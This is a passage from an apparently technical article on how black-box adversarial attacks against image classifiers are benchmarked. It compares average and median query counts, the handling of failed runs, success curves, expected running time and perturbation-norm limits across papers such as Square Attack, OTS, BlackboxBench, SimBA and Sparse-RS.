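On the images that every attack fooled, Square Attack has the lowest average and median query counts on every network. Restricting the comparison to these images lowers its average on Inception v3 from 1,100 queries to 352, while SimBA-DCT's hardly changes. Bandits also overtakes SimBA-DCT on that network. This comparison is fair in that no attack gets a lower average or median by failing on the hard images.

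Limiting the comparison to images that both attacks can fool doesn't remove every disagreement between the average and the median. On ResNet-50, Bandits still has a lower median query count than SimBA-DCT but a higher average, so its tail is longer.

The pairing also discards many images. Given the failure rates, the shared set on Inception v3 must contain between 48% and 65% of the images. Square Attack's two averages then imply that it used an average of between about 1,900 and 2,800 queries on the images where it succeeded and at least one rival failed, compared with 352 on the shared images. The paired table leaves out all the images where only some attacks succeeded, including these, on which Square Attack did best relative to its rivals. The shared set also depends on the weakest attack in the comparison, so adding a fourth, weaker attack would shrink it and change the other attacks'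 averages without any of them being rerun.

Averages over all images include the hard ones. On Inception v3, these averages are about 1,730 queries for Square Attack, 2,320 for Bandits and 3,970 for SimBA-DCT. Square Attack leads by either method in this test.

The same check puts Square Attack behind Bandits in the targeted L2 test, which used 200 images and a limit of 60,000 queries. Square Attack has the lowest average query count over successful attacks, 19,794 against 20,489 for Bandits, but it failed on 33.5% of the images and Bandits on 24.5%. Counting each failure as 60,000 queries raises the averages to about 33,300 for Square Attack and 30,200 for Bandits.

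### RIBA and Square Attack in 2026

Square Attack was still the main rival in September 2026, when *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* introduced RIBA. For each image, RIBA trains a small network to predict which changes will work, and uses the predictions to choose its next query. The researchers ran all the attacks themselves on the same images, with a limit of 10,000 queries, and calculated average and median query counts over successful attacks. They limited perturbations to an L∞ norm of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.05 on ImageNet.

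| Network | Attack | Fooling rate | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (CIFAR-10) | SimBA | 99.81% | 233 | 116 |
| | Square Attack | 100% | 147 | 67 |
| | RIBA | 100% | 107 | 50 |
| Inception v3 (ImageNet) | SimBA | 84.8% | 1,567 | 1,021 |
| | Square Attack | 99.6% | 221 | 31 |
| | RIBA | 99.2% | 239 | 66 |
| ViT-B/16 (ImageNet) | SimBA | 80.4% | 1,154 | 690 |
| | Square Attack | 99.9% | 204 | 102 |
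| | RIBA | 100% | 311 | 79 |

On CIFAR-10, the average and the median give the same ranking, with RIBA first, Square Attack second and SimBA third. The attacks fool almost every image, so including failures in the statistics makes little difference. The tails are also similar, since each attack's average is about twice its median. RIBA fools more images than Square Attack at every query limit tested, so its lead doesn't depend on the choice of statistic.

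The average and median can disagree even when fooling rates are near 100%. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which has a different structure from the other two networks. RIBA and Square Attack both fool it on almost every image, but RIBA has the lower median query count and Square Attack the lower average. RIBA averaged at least 543 queries on its slower half of the images, and Square Attack averaged at most 407 on its own slower half.

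RIBA suggests that Square Attack's stripes, which were designed for convolutional networks such as Inception v3, work less well on transformers. This fits the results: between Inception v3 and ViT-B/16, Square Attack's median more than triples, from 31 to 102, while its average falls slightly. A worse starting pattern would slow the attack mainly on easy images, as in the experiment with stripes and random noise.

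On Inception v3, both the average and the median favour Square Attack, but RIBA does better on the hardest images. Over the hardest 5%, RIBA averages 2,069 queries and Square Attack 2,779. If these are each attack's slowest successes, they account for about 63% of the queries in Square Attack's successful runs and 43% in RIBA's. Square Attack's lead of 18 queries in the overall average is also fragile, because its own average on this network differed by more than that between its inventors' test (197) and this one (221). Its lead in the median, 31 against 66, is much more convincing.

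Each paper's abstract highlights the statistic that favours its own attack. The *Square Attack* abstract gives the twofold to sevenfold advantage over DFO in average queries but omits the medians. The RIBA abstract gives the attack's 22.5% lower median on ViT-B/16 but not its average there, which is 52% higher than Square Attack's.

Averages remain common in tests of defences. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (October 2026) tests against several attacks, including Bandits and Square Attack, and reports success rates and average queries with a limit of 1,000 queries per image. Under that limit, attack A from the earlier example would have a fooling rate of 95% and a successes-only average of 20 queries, because its five hard images would count as failures and be left out of the average.

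## Opportunistic Target Selection: a better attack with a worse median

An attack's median can get worse because the attack has improved. Tariolle and Yger (2026) report a clear case in *Opportunistic Target Selection*. Their method, OTS, modifies existing untargeted attacks. Many such attacks try only to lower the probability of the correct class, so the search drifts between hundreds of wrong classes without settling on one. With OTS, the attack runs normally for a few iterations, picks the most probable wrong class, and pushes towards it from then on. Any wrong label still counts as a success.

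The main test, from May 2026, covers SimBA, Square Attack and Bandits on five ordinary ImageNet networks, with 100 images per network and an L∞ limit of 8/255. With 10,000 iterations per image, OTS raised SimBA's fooling rate on ResNet-50 from 43% to 70%, and Square Attack's from 81% to 94%. On the other four networks, Square Attack already succeeded on every image without OTS. OTS did not help Bandits on any of the five. The choice of class matters, because when the researchers aimed at a random wrong class instead, the two ResNet-50 rates fell to 14% and 53%.

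Square Attack is normally stronger than this. Its standard version uses a margin loss, which compares the score of the correct class with that of the strongest wrong class, so it already has a kind of target. To isolate the effect of OTS, Tariolle and Yger replaced this with a cross-entropy loss, which depends only on the probability of the correct class. They then compared the two losses in an ablation, a test that changes one component at a time, on ResNet-50 with a limit of 15,000 iterations. Each iteration of Square Attack uses one query.

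| Version of Square Attack | Fooling rate | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 85.0% | 2,601 | 335 |
| Cross-entropy with OTS | 98.0% | 1,791 | 756 |
| Cross-entropy, target known in advance | 99.0% | 1,865 | 640 |
| Margin | 98.7% | 1,453 | 366 |
| Margin with OTS | 98.7% | 1,583 | 396 |

The attack in the third row aims from the start at the class that the plain version eventually reached, which no real attacker could know in advance. OTS nearly matches this attack. OTS fools 13 more images per hundred than the plain cross-entropy version and has a lower mean, but its median is more than twice as high.

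### Survivor bias

Tariolle and Yger attribute the higher median to survivor bias. The median covers only the images on which the attack succeeds. With OTS, the attack also succeeds on hard images where it would otherwise fail, and these take many iterations, which raises the median.

Suppose the plain attack fools 85 of 100 images, and OTS fools the same 85 at the same speed plus 13 slower ones. The median then moves from the 43rd-fastest image to the midpoint between the 49th and the 50th, so it rises even though no image has become slower to fool. At its median of 335 iterations, the plain attack had fooled about 42.5% of all images, while OTS had fooled about 49% at its median of 756. Because the two medians correspond to different success rates, we can't use them to tell which version is faster on a typical image.

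Survivor bias certainly pushes the median up here, but it may not explain the whole rise. If it did, the plain attack would also need about 756 iterations to fool 49% of the images, and the table doesn't show whether it does. Square Attack with the margin loss fools 98.7% of images with a median of 366, so an attack can fool the hard images and still be quick on the typical one. OTS may slow the attack on some easier images, perhaps by committing to a poor class. A median over the images that both versions fooled would settle this. Tariolle and Yger define a paired mean of that kind, but the ablation table doesn't include it.

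The table also doesn't show whether its means include failures. For their main test, Tariolle and Yger use a censored mean, which counts each failure as the full limit ("censored" is the statistical term for a measurement known only to exceed some value). If the ablation does the same, 2,601 and 1,791 are averages over all images. If its means cover only successes, the averages over all images are 0.85 × 2,601 + 0.15 × 15,000 = 4,461 for the plain version and 0.98 × 1,791 + 0.02 × 15,000 = 2,055 with OTS.

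| Change when OTS is added | If the table's mean covers all images | If it covers successes only |
|---|---|---|
| All-images average | 2,601 to 1,791 | 4,461 to 2,055 |
| Successes-only average | 413 to 1,521 | 2,601 to 1,791 |

The average over all images falls by 31% or 54%, depending on the interpretation. The average over successes alone falls under one interpretation but nearly quadruples under the other, for the same reason that the median rises.

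Another table in the paper has figures for SimBA with OTS that make the successes-only reading more likely. Under the same limit, this attack fooled 85.1% of images with a mean of 4,889 queries and a median of 4,075. If that mean counted each failure as 15,000, the successes would average only about 3,120, well below their median. That would be strange, because query counts normally have a long tail of slow images.

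### How papers count failures

In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Bayesian Optimization*, Shukla, Willmott and colleagues (2019) compute the average and median query counts over successes only. The best argument for this convention is that it uses only measured counts, whereas including failures would require the experimenter to choose a count for each one.

The convention can exaggerate a lead even when the fooling rates are close. Shukla and colleagues' Bayes-Attack builds a statistical model of the classifier's answers and uses it to choose the next query. With a limit of 200 queries on ResNet-50, it fooled 74.2% of images with an average of 17 queries, while the Parsimonious attack fooled 72.3% with an average of 79. The paper describes this as 80% fewer queries. If each failure counts as 200 queries, the averages are about 64 and 113, a reduction of 43%. Both attacks use all 200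 queries on more than a quarter of the images, and those queries make up most of Bayes-Attack's total.

Croce and colleagues average over all images in their tests of Sparse-RS, so an attack can't improve its average by giving up on hard images. Tariolle and Yger chose the same convention for their main test because it penalises both slow searches and failures.

Some papers use both the average over successes and the average over all images. The plots in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* show successes-only averages, but its headline claim that SignHunter needs 2.5 times fewer queries uses the all-images average, which counts each failure as 10,000 queries. Li and colleagues and *Switching Transferable Gradient Directions for Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* also report both, so a reader can check the arithmetic and tell whether an attack leads because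 it succeeds in fewer queries or because it fails less often. The commentary in the SWITCH supplement wrongly says that a low success rate lowers the all-images average, but the supplement's tables show that it raises the average.

Counting a failure as Q queries still understates how many queries it would take to fool that image. Tariolle and Yger argue that their estimates of the queries OTS saves are therefore conservative, because the plain attacks fail more often. That is true for SimBA and Square Attack. With Bandits, however, OTS lowered the fooling rate from 37% to 34% across the five networks, so the undercounting favours OTS.

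The choice of Q can also distort a comparison within a single paper. In the same test, Bandits had a limit of 5,000 iterations and SimBA had 10,000. Plain Bandits fooled 37% of images over all five networks, with a censored mean of 3,254, and plain SimBA fooled 67%, with a censored mean of 5,426. The mean for Bandits is lower largely because each of its failures counts as 5,000 instead of 10,000. If its limit were 10,000 and it had no further successes, its mean would be about 6,400.

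### The success curve

A success curve gives a fuller account than any of these averages, and nobody has to assign a cost to the failures.

On the plot, the all-images average is the area above the curve up to Q. The area under the curve is Q minus this average, so ranking attacks by either number gives the same order at any given limit.

Li and colleagues introduced the curve and its area because a few slow images can have a large effect on an average. The curve shows how many slow images there are and how slow they are, but the area is the query limit minus that same average, so it has the same problem.

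If two attacks' curves cross, which one has the higher fooling rate depends on the query limit Q. Bayes-Attack had the highest rate for limits below 200 queries, but Parsimonious and Bandits both had higher rates above 1,000. Shukla and colleagues wanted an attack for very small budgets, so they reasonably compared averages at 200, but a table with Q at 10,000 would have shown a different winner.

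An attack that leads at low query limits can keep the lower average query count long after another attack has overtaken it in fooling rate. In targeted tests, SWITCH had the highest fooling rate for limits under 1,000 queries. By 10,000 queries on the network DenseNet-121, it had fooled 74.7% of images, compared with 87.5% for RGF, an attack that estimates gradients by probing in random directions. SWITCH still had the lower average over all images, 3,457 against 4,512, where each unfooled image counts as the full limit. If neither attack fooled another image, each extra query in the limit would add about 0.253 to SWITCH's average and 0.125 to RGF's, so RGF would have the lower average beyond a limit of about 18,000.

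Tariolle and Yger credit their use of success curves to *An Empirical Study of Derivative-Free-Optimization Algorithms for Targeted Black-Box Attacks* (Ughi, Abrol and Tanner, 2020; journal version 2022). Shukla and colleagues had already plotted such curves in 2019, and Li and colleagues added the area under them in 2020. Ughi and colleagues based their comparison mainly on these curves, running five attacks on the same images and plotting a separate set of curves for each limit on perturbation size.

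Their results show that a success curve also depends heavily on the network. With an L∞ limit of 10% of the channel range, Square Attack did best on an ordinary ImageNet network. On a network trained to resist adversarial examples, Square Attack fooled only 7% of images within 15,000 queries, while Parsimonious fooled 33%. Ughi and colleagues' own attack, which repeatedly fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs, fooled 24%.

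### Expected running time

Researchers who benchmark optimisation algorithms have the same problem with failed runs, and they have a measure that penalises failures more heavily. Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016), in *COCO*, imagine restarting a search each time it fails, until it succeeds. If each run succeeds with probability p, there will be (1 − p)/p failures on average before the first success. With Q queries per failure, this gives

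expected running time = successes-only average + Q(1 − p)/p.

The measure has gone by several names, including ENES, success performance and average runtime, according to *Study of the Fractal decomposition based metaheuristic on low-dimensional Black-Box optimization problems* (2022). It equals the total number of queries spent divided by the number of images fooled, or equivalently the all-images average divided by p.

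In the OTS ablation, the expected running time falls from 5,248 to 2,097 queries if the table's means cover successes only, and from 3,060 to 1,828 if they cover all images. Failures add much more to the expected running time of the version of SWITCH that never reverses direction. It fooled 25.6% of images with an average of 399 queries per success, so its expected running time is about 29,500 queries, compared with about 315 for full SWITCH.

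The restart interpretation makes sense only if every run has the same chance of success. Hansen and colleagues run each algorithm on shifted or rotated copies of one mathematical function and treat the copies as repetitions of a single problem. A companion paper on their benchmarking platform, also called *COCO* (2016), warns that simulated restarts are valid only when different instances can be treated as random repetitions.

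Restarting an attack can't help on a photograph that no alteration within the size limit would turn into a success. Suppose 15 of 100 images are like this, and the attack always fools the classifier on the other 85. With Q at 15,000, the formula adds about 2,650 queries to each success to account for restarts, even though the 85 images never need one and no number of restarts would succeed on the other 15. Doubling Q would double the added queries without fooling the classifier on any more images. Hansen and colleagues require a success probability above zero, and acknowledge that the result is harder to interpret when instances differ in difficulty.

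Someone who attacks a large batch and doesn't care which images are fooled can still read the number as the average number of queries per fooled image. To estimate how many queries restarts would take, an experimenter would have to attack each image many times with different random seeds and estimate p separately for each image.

### Images that fall at once or not at all

Tariolle and Yger also attacked two ImageNet networks trained to resist adversarial examples, using 50 images. SimBA succeeded on 22% to 28% of the images and Square Attack on 56% to 70%. OTS made no significant difference to either attack.

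They explain this by how difficulty was distributed across the images. On the hardened ResNet-50, for most images, the attack either succeeded within 100 iterations or failed to succeed before the limit. Of the 50 images, each version of the attack failed on 21 or 22 and succeeded after more than 100 iterations on 9 or 10, which leaves about 19 on which it succeeded quickly. OTS helps mainly on images of medium difficulty, and this network had few of them.

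Tariolle and Yger's own results give some reason to doubt that the surviving images are "genuinely infeasible", as they call them. Under the same size limit, Square Attack fooled at least 28% of the images after SimBA had failed on them, and those images would have seemed infeasible to anyone who tried only SimBA.

When images divide this sharply, the average over all images mostly reflects the fooling rate. With a limit of 10,000 iterations, the 22 failures out of 50 add 4,400 iterations to the average, while the 19 quick successes add fewer than 40. Doubling the limit would add another 4,400 if no more attacks succeeded.

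If 19 images took 50 iterations each and 10 took 1,000, the successes-only average would be 378, which is typical of neither group. For such a network, the share of images fooled within 100 iterations (here about 38%) and the share fooled by the limit (about 57%) are more informative.

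## BlackboxBench: perturbation size as a limit or as a result

Square Attack stays within a fixed size limit, so the only results to measure are whether it finds a wrong label and how soon. Most decision-based attacks instead start with an image that already has a wrong label, such as random noise or a photograph of something else, because a query gives them no information until the label changes. They then move the image towards the original while keeping the label wrong. HopSkipJump (HSJA), for example, repeatedly estimates which way the decision boundary faces, takes a step, and then bisects the line back to the original to find the boundary again. Every image counts as fooled from the start, so the score is the size of the perturbation that remains after a given number of queries.

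The same notation covers both designs. Let d_i(q) be the size of the smallest change an attack has found within q queries that causes image i to be misclassified. This size never increases as q grows. With a size limit of ε, image i counts as fooled once d_i(q) ≤ ε, and its query count T_i is the first q at which that happens. The fooling rate is the share of images with d_i(Q) ≤ ε.

The choice of ε can determine which attack ranks higher. Suppose two decision-based attacks run on five images for 1,000 queries each and produce perturbations with the following L2 sizes.

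| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Sizes after 1,000 queries | 1, 2, 2.5, 9, 10 | 3.5, 3.5, 4, 4, 4 |
| Average size | 4.9 | 3.8 |
| Median size | 2.5 | 4 |
| Fooling rate at a limit of 3 | 60% | 0% |
| Fooling rate at a limit of 4 | 60% | 100% |

A does better on median perturbation size and on fooling rate at the lower size limit, while B does better on average size and on fooling rate at the higher limit. The median size is roughly the limit at which the fooling rate reaches 50%, so a paper that reports only the median gives only one point on the curve of fooling rate against size limit.

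A shrinking attack is more practical for measuring the fooling rate at several limits. One run gives d_i(Q) for every image, and an experimenter can use those values to compute the fooling rate at any limit in the same norm. An attack that searches inside a fixed limit needs a new run for each limit.

### Twenty-nine attacks under one protocol

*BlackboxBench* tested 13 decision-based and 16 score-based attacks under common settings, in 1,618 combinations of attack, network and setting. It also tested 30 transfer attacks.

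| Setting for query-based attacks | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 10,000 | 1,000, one per class |
| Ordinary networks | 4 | 5 |
| Adversarially trained networks | 2 | 3 |
| L∞ limit | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| L2 limit | 1 | 3 |
| Query limit, untargeted | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Query limit, targeted | 100,000 | 100,000 |

The targeted limit is ten times higher because most of the attacks would not have fooled a single image within 10,000 queries.

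The benchmark reports fooling rate, average queries and median queries. The fooling rate covers only images that were not already misclassified, and both query statistics cover only successes, so these measures have the weaknesses seen in the OTS results. One figure, which plots the query count of each image on ResNet-50, also includes failures of decision-based attacks, plotted at the query limit, and images on which a score-based attack could not start, plotted at zero. Averages calculated from that figure would therefore not match those in the main results.

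BlackboxBench also checks how much the results depend on the choice of images, which most papers do not. The ranking of the attacks stayed the same across five random sets of 1,000 ImageNet images, one per class. Results for single images varied widely, but averaging over 1,000 classes removes most of that variation. The standard deviation between such sets is at most 1.6 percentage points for a fooling rate and 158 queries for an average query count, where individual counts range from 0 to 10,000.

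CISA, the top decision-based attack, and MCG, the top score-based attack, both use substitute networks. Substitutes give an attacker extra information, and Suya and colleagues' test of Square Attack showed how much they can lower a query count. Among score-based attacks that rely on queries alone, Square Attack is the best random-search attack and SignHunter is the best gradient-estimation attack.

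### Turning a distance into a success

*BlackboxBench* sets the same size and query limits for decision-based attacks as for score-based ones, and its main results give a fooling rate for both. Presumably the rule above applies, so an image counts as fooled if the attack shrinks the change to the size limit before running out of queries. However, the paper never states the rule in those words, and its pseudocode for decision-based attacks, taken literally, would stop at the first updated image with a wrong label. Anyone reproducing the fooling rates would have to check the code.

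Elsewhere in the same paper, perturbation size is the result. To study the query limit, the researchers held the fooling rate of the decision-based attacks at 100% and plotted the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared change per channel value, against the number of queries. To study the size limit, they left these attacks out, arguing that the kind of limit used for score-based attacks does not apply to a search that starts outside it. That seems too strict, since they had applied such a limit in the main results, and the final distances would have given the fooling rate at every size limit without more attack runs.

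In 2019, Guo and colleagues needed a threshold when they attacked Google's labelling service with SimBA and with LFBA, a decision-based attack. They tried to remove the service's top three labels for each of 50 images. They counted an LFBA run as a success if the L2 size of its perturbation was no larger than the largest among SimBA's successes. After 5,000 queries, SimBA had succeeded on about 70% of the images and LFBA on 25%. The gap is about five standard errors, so the small sample is not a serious worry.

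The threshold is more debatable. It is lenient to LFBA, because most of SimBA's changes must have been smaller, but it comes from the results of the attack under test. One unusually large SimBA success would have loosened it for LFBA, and a stricter rule, applied to both attacks, might have widened or narrowed the gap. But LFBA has a fooling rate of 100% in the same paper's ImageNet table, where its perturbation size had no limit, so any threshold makes its rate more informative.

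A fixed limit also changes how precisely a decision-based attack must locate the decision boundary. Wang, Zuo and colleagues, who presented the attack ADBA at the AAAI conference in 2025, observe that such attacks typically search for a good direction in which to change the image, and locate the boundary along each direction by an exact search that takes many queries. When size is the result, this precision is useful because every reduction in distance improves the score. When the change only has to fit within ε, a single query at distance ε shows whether a given direction is good enough. An attack built to minimise distance can therefore seem to waste queries in a fixed-limit test, while one that stops at the limit will compare poorly on average perturbation size.

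### How far the ranking depends on the settings

The size limit affects how well a test can distinguish between attacks. *BlackboxBench* varied the L∞ limit for score-based attacks. At 1/255, no attack fooled more than 31% of images. At 32/255, the NES attack fooled 79% and every other attack fooled 100%, so the test could no longer rank the others.

At the small limit of 1/255, the attacks with substitute networks also lost their lead. The best of them, MCG, had 31%, the same as Square Attack, which uses no substitutes. Yet BlackboxBench states that four attacks with substitutes (MCG, PRGF, BASES and CG-Attack) beat the others at every limit. Even the four-point gap between MCG and the Parsimonious attack, which had 27%, is only moderately secure, because it is about two standard errors for two separate samples of 1,000 images.

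Lowering the query limit changes the ranking of the attacks in a different way. On ResNet-50, almost all the untargeted score-based attacks reach a high fooling rate by 10,000 queries. One of them, AdvFlow, needs many queries on every image, and nearly all its successes come at about the same query count. It would rank near the top in a table with Q set to 10,000 and at the bottom in one with a much smaller Q. Among decision-based attacks, CISA's perturbations shrink fastest at the start and those of RayS and SFA also shrink quickly, while those of OPT and Sign-OPT remain large even after many queries.

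Among decision-based attacks, the choice of norm affects first place less than the lower ranks. CISA is the best in all four combinations of norm and goal. Random searches needed clearly fewer queries than most gradient estimators in the untargeted L∞ test on ResNet-50, but this may not hold for L2, since RayS and SFA were designed to reduce L∞. The researchers implemented most attacks in both norms, including some designed for only one, so a weak result may be due to the adaptation. The norm's effect on rankings is clearer among transfer attacks. Of those that modify the optimisation step, PGN does best under the L∞ limit, but under the L2 limit VT leads for untargeted attacks and NI-FGSM for targeted ones.

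Networks also differ in how hard they are to fool, and their ranking depends on the attack. With most attacks, ConvNeXt-T (a recent convolutional network) and the transformer ViT-B/16 were harder to fool than ResNet-50 and VGG-19. Inception v3 was about as resistant as the two newer networks, or more resistant, against Sign-OPT, Bandits, AdvFlow and Parsimonious.

The measure behind this comparison divides the average query count of successful runs by the fooling rate. It resembles the expected running time but is flawed because it omits the queries that failed runs used. Suppose an attack with a limit of 10,000 queries fools 60% of images on network X, with an average of 600 queries, and 100% on network Y, with an average of 1,100. The ratio is 1,000 for X and 1,100 for Y, so Y appears harder to attack, even though the attack failed on 40% of the images on X. The expected running times are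 about 7,270 for X and 1,100 for Y. The benchmark's conclusion about the newer networks probably still holds, because they tended to have both higher query counts and lower fooling rates. When one network has both a higher query count and a higher fooling rate than another, the ratio could put them in the wrong order.

### What hardened networks reveal

Adversarial training makes a network harder to fool by including altered images in its training data. In the targeted L∞ tests in *BlackboxBench*, far fewer attacks succeeded on adversarially trained networks than on an ordinary ResNet-50, but the successful ones took about as many queries. With RND, a defence that adds random noise to each query, attacks needed more queries, but the fooling rate fell little or not at all.

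Noise increases T_i for most images, while adversarial training pushes it beyond the query limit for many. An average over successes alone does not capture the second effect. Suppose an attack averages 5,000 queries per success on both an ordinary and a hardened network, but fools 95% of images on the first and 60% on the second. With Q at 100,000, its averages over all images are 9,750 and 43,000.

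For transfer attacks, the fooling rate on a hardened network can be almost the same whichever attack is used. The BlackboxBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 includes an ordinary version of the network WRN-28-10 and one hardened by adversarial training. The figures below are the lowest and highest fooling rates in two of its tables, both for altered images built on the network VGG-19.

| Table | Attacks | Ordinary WRN-28-10 | Hardened WRN-28-10 |
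|---|---|---|---|
| Lower success rates | 26 | 47.8% to 91.7% | 4.3% to 5.1% |
| Higher success rates | 28 | 52.9% to 97.7% | 31.9% to 33.8% |

The attacks differ by more than 40 points on the ordinary network and by two points or less on the hardened one, so the differences in the last column are noise and can't be used to rank the attacks. The rates in that column reflect the relation between the network and the substitute. Altered images built on hardened substitutes transferred better to other hardened networks than images built on ordinary substitutes did. BlackboxBench attributes this to the spatial frequencies to which each kind of network responds. A rate of 5% therefore doesn't mean that the other 95% of the images are safe from an attacker with a better-suited substitute.

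Attacks that query the network directly still differ widely on hardened networks. In the targeted L∞ test, RayS and SFA fooled every defended network on more than 70% of images. QEBA, NonLinear-BA and PSBA, which build on HopSkipJump, succeeded on around 40%, and OPT and Sign-OPT often failed on every image. MCG lost only 10 to 15% of its fooling rate relative to the ordinary ResNet-50.

These rates are a limited measure of general robustness for two reasons. First, two of the benchmark's hardened ResNet-50s were trained against changes of nearly the same size as the test limits. One was trained against changes of 8/255 in L∞, just above the benchmark's limit of 0.03, and the other against changes of 3 in L2. A larger limit or the other norm could give a quite different rate. Second, hardening lowers accuracy on unaltered ImageNet images, from 76.1% for the ordinary ResNet-50 to 54.5% and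 62.8% for these two networks.

A fooling rate doesn't show this loss of accuracy on unattacked images, because it counts only images the network classified correctly before the attack. If an attack limited to 1/255 fools 31% of the images that the ordinary ResNet-50 gets right, the robust error is 1 − 0.761 × 0.69, or 47.5%. The network trained against 8/255 is wrong on 45.5% of images before any attack. So at the smallest limit, hardening barely lowers robust error, and its benefit appears only as the allowed change grows.

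### SimBA: three results and no L2 limit

Guo and colleagues used a third approach in their original test of SimBA. They fixed the step length and the maximum number of steps, set no limit on L2, and reported the fooling rate, the average number of queries and the average L2 size. The target was ResNet-50 for every attack except AutoZOOM, whose published results are for Inception v3.

| Goal | Attack | Fooling rate | Average L2 | Average queries |
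|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, label only | Boundary Attack | 100% | 5.98 | 123,407 |
| | Opt-attack | 100% | 6.98 | 71,100 |
| | LFBA | 100% | 6.34 | 30,000 |
| Untargeted, scores | QL-attack | 85.4% | 8.27 | 28,174 |
| | Bandits | 80.5% | 5.00 | 5,251 |
| | SimBA | 98.6% | 3.98 | 1,665 |
| | SimBA-DCT | 97.8% | 3.06 | 1,283 |
| Targeted, scores | QL-attack | 98.7% | 11.39 | 20,614 |
| | AutoZOOM | 100% | 26.74 | 13,525 |
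| | SimBA | 100% | 9.53 | 7,899 |
| | SimBA-DCT | 96.5% | 7.04 | 8,824 |

Some of these comparisons are valid without a common limit. Both versions of SimBA beat Bandits on all three measures, so they rank higher however queries are weighed against size. They also use far fewer queries and make much smaller changes than the label-only attacks, but those attacks received less information per query, and their 100% fooling rate follows from starting with an image the model already mislabels. Their query counts also depend on when the experimenters stop them, because an attack that keeps shrinking its perturbation has no natural end. The round 30,000 for LFBA looks like such a stopping point, and stopping earlier would have given a lower count and a larger change.

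AutoZOOM and QL-attack are harder to rank. In the targeted test, AutoZOOM used 34% fewer queries, but its average perturbation was 2.3 times as large. The attacks were also tested on different networks, which makes them harder to compare. Even on the same network, this result would not show that AutoZOOM searches more efficiently, because an attack can use fewer queries by making larger perturbations.

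SimBA's design lets us estimate the trade-off between query count and perturbation size. Guo and colleagues measured how much one step lowers the probability of the correct class and found that the drop is, on average, almost proportional to the step length. If this holds throughout the search, steps k times as long produce the same total drop with 1/k as many accepted steps. SimBA's L2 size is the step length times the square root of the number of accepted steps, so it becomes √k times as large. Doubling the step length would therefore halve the queries and increase the L2 size by 41%.

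By this estimate, SimBA could have matched Bandits' average L2 of 5.00 with about 1,050 queries instead of 1,665, a 37% reduction with no change to the method. A rival attack that reported 1,050 queries at an L2 of 5.00 would therefore deserve no credit for using fewer queries than SimBA's published figure. The estimate is rough because proportionality for single steps may not hold over hundreds of them, but a new attack should at least save more queries than the older one could save by taking longer steps.

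A cleaner method is to fix one of the three quantities and plot the other two against each other. Fixing the size gives the success curve, fixing the number of queries gives the fooling rate at each size limit, and fixing the fooling rate gives the size still needed after each number of queries. *BlackboxBench* contains a plot of each kind, but the first two cover only score-based attacks and the third only decision-based ones, so no plot shows both families. The missing curves for decision-based attacks could be computed from their d_i(q) values.

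### Why L2 and L∞ limits cannot be converted

Even a complete curve measures robustness in only one norm. The L2 size of a change to an image with n channel values ranges from its L∞ size, when only one value changes, to √n times that size, when every value changes by the same amount. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 channel values, so the ratio of L2 size to L∞ size can be anything from 1 to about 388.

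Changing every channel value by 8/255 gives an L2 size of about 12.2. Turning 49 pixels from black to white gives nearly the same L2 size, because it changes 147 channel values by 1 each, and √147 is about 12.1. Its L∞ size, however, is 1, about 32 times that of the first change. An L2 limit of 12.2 therefore admits both changes, while an L∞ limit of 8/255 admits only the first. Converting one limit into the other requires knowing how the attack spreads its changes, which is also why some comparisons limit the number of pixels directly.

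In the basic form of SimBA, for example, each accepted step changes one channel value by 0.2, or 51 on the scale from 0 to 255. The first accepted step is therefore more than six times as large as an L∞ limit of 8/255 allows, although the final perturbation has an average L2 size of only 3.98, which corresponds to roughly 400 changed values, fewer than 0.3% of the total. Anyone who runs SimBA under an L∞ limit has to shorten its steps or use different directions, and is then testing a modified attack.

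The two limits in *BlackboxBench* are not equivalent either. On a 224 × 224 image, the L∞ limit of 0.03 permits an L2 size of up to 11.6, almost four times the benchmark's L2 limit of 3. On CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 channel values, the same L∞ limit permits an L2 size of up to 1.66, compared with an L2 limit of 1. A higher fooling rate under L∞ than under L2 would therefore not show that the L∞ attacks are better, and a gap measured on one dataset may not hold on the other.

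The plots of shrinking changes also mix norms, because they measure L∞ attacks by MSE, which is the squared L2 size divided by n. A change of 0.03 to every channel value has an MSE of 0.0009 and just meets the L∞ limit. A change of 0.3 to 1% of the values has the same MSE but is ten times that limit. An attack that reduces L∞ efficiently could therefore look mediocre in these plots.

Image size alone can change a fooling rate under a fixed L∞ limit. In another test, BlackboxBench resized ImageNet images to between 32 and 400 pixels a side, kept the limit at 0.03, and found that attacks succeeded less often on the small images. It explains that with fewer dimensions, an attack has to move an image further to reach the decision boundary. The limit also allows less movement on small images, with a maximum L2 distance of 1.66 at 32 pixels a side and 20.8 at 400.

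## Sparse-RS: fixing the number of pixels

A sparse attack works under an L0 limit, so it can change only a few pixels, but each by any amount. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2019) compares such changes to broken pixels or dirt on a windscreen.

Croce and colleagues built Sparse-RS, a score-based attack, for this setting. It picks k pixels at random, where k is the pixel limit, and sets each of their channel values to the minimum or maximum, 0 or 1. At each step it restores some of these pixels, changes the same number of new ones, and keeps the swap if the scores move towards a misclassification. Every candidate changes all k pixels, on the theory that larger changes find errors sooner.

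### More pixels, fewer queries

The main test used 500 ImageNet images, two networks (VGG-16-BN and ResNet-50), limits of 50 and 150 pixels, and at most 10,000 queries per image.

| Network | Pixel limit | Fooling rate | All-images average | All-images median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 50 | 97.6% | 737 | 88 |
| VGG | 150 | 100% | 171 | 25 |
| ResNet | 50 | 94.6% | 1,176 | 150 |
| ResNet | 150 | 100% | 359 | 49 |

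Raising the pixel limit from 50 to 150 cut the average number of queries by 77% on VGG and 69% on ResNet, and the medians by about as much. The averages fell partly because no attacks failed with 150 pixels, whereas failures contributed about 240 of the 737 queries on VGG with 50. Successful attacks also became faster. With 50 pixels they averaged about 510 queries on VGG and 670 on ResNet, far more than the averages with 150 pixels.

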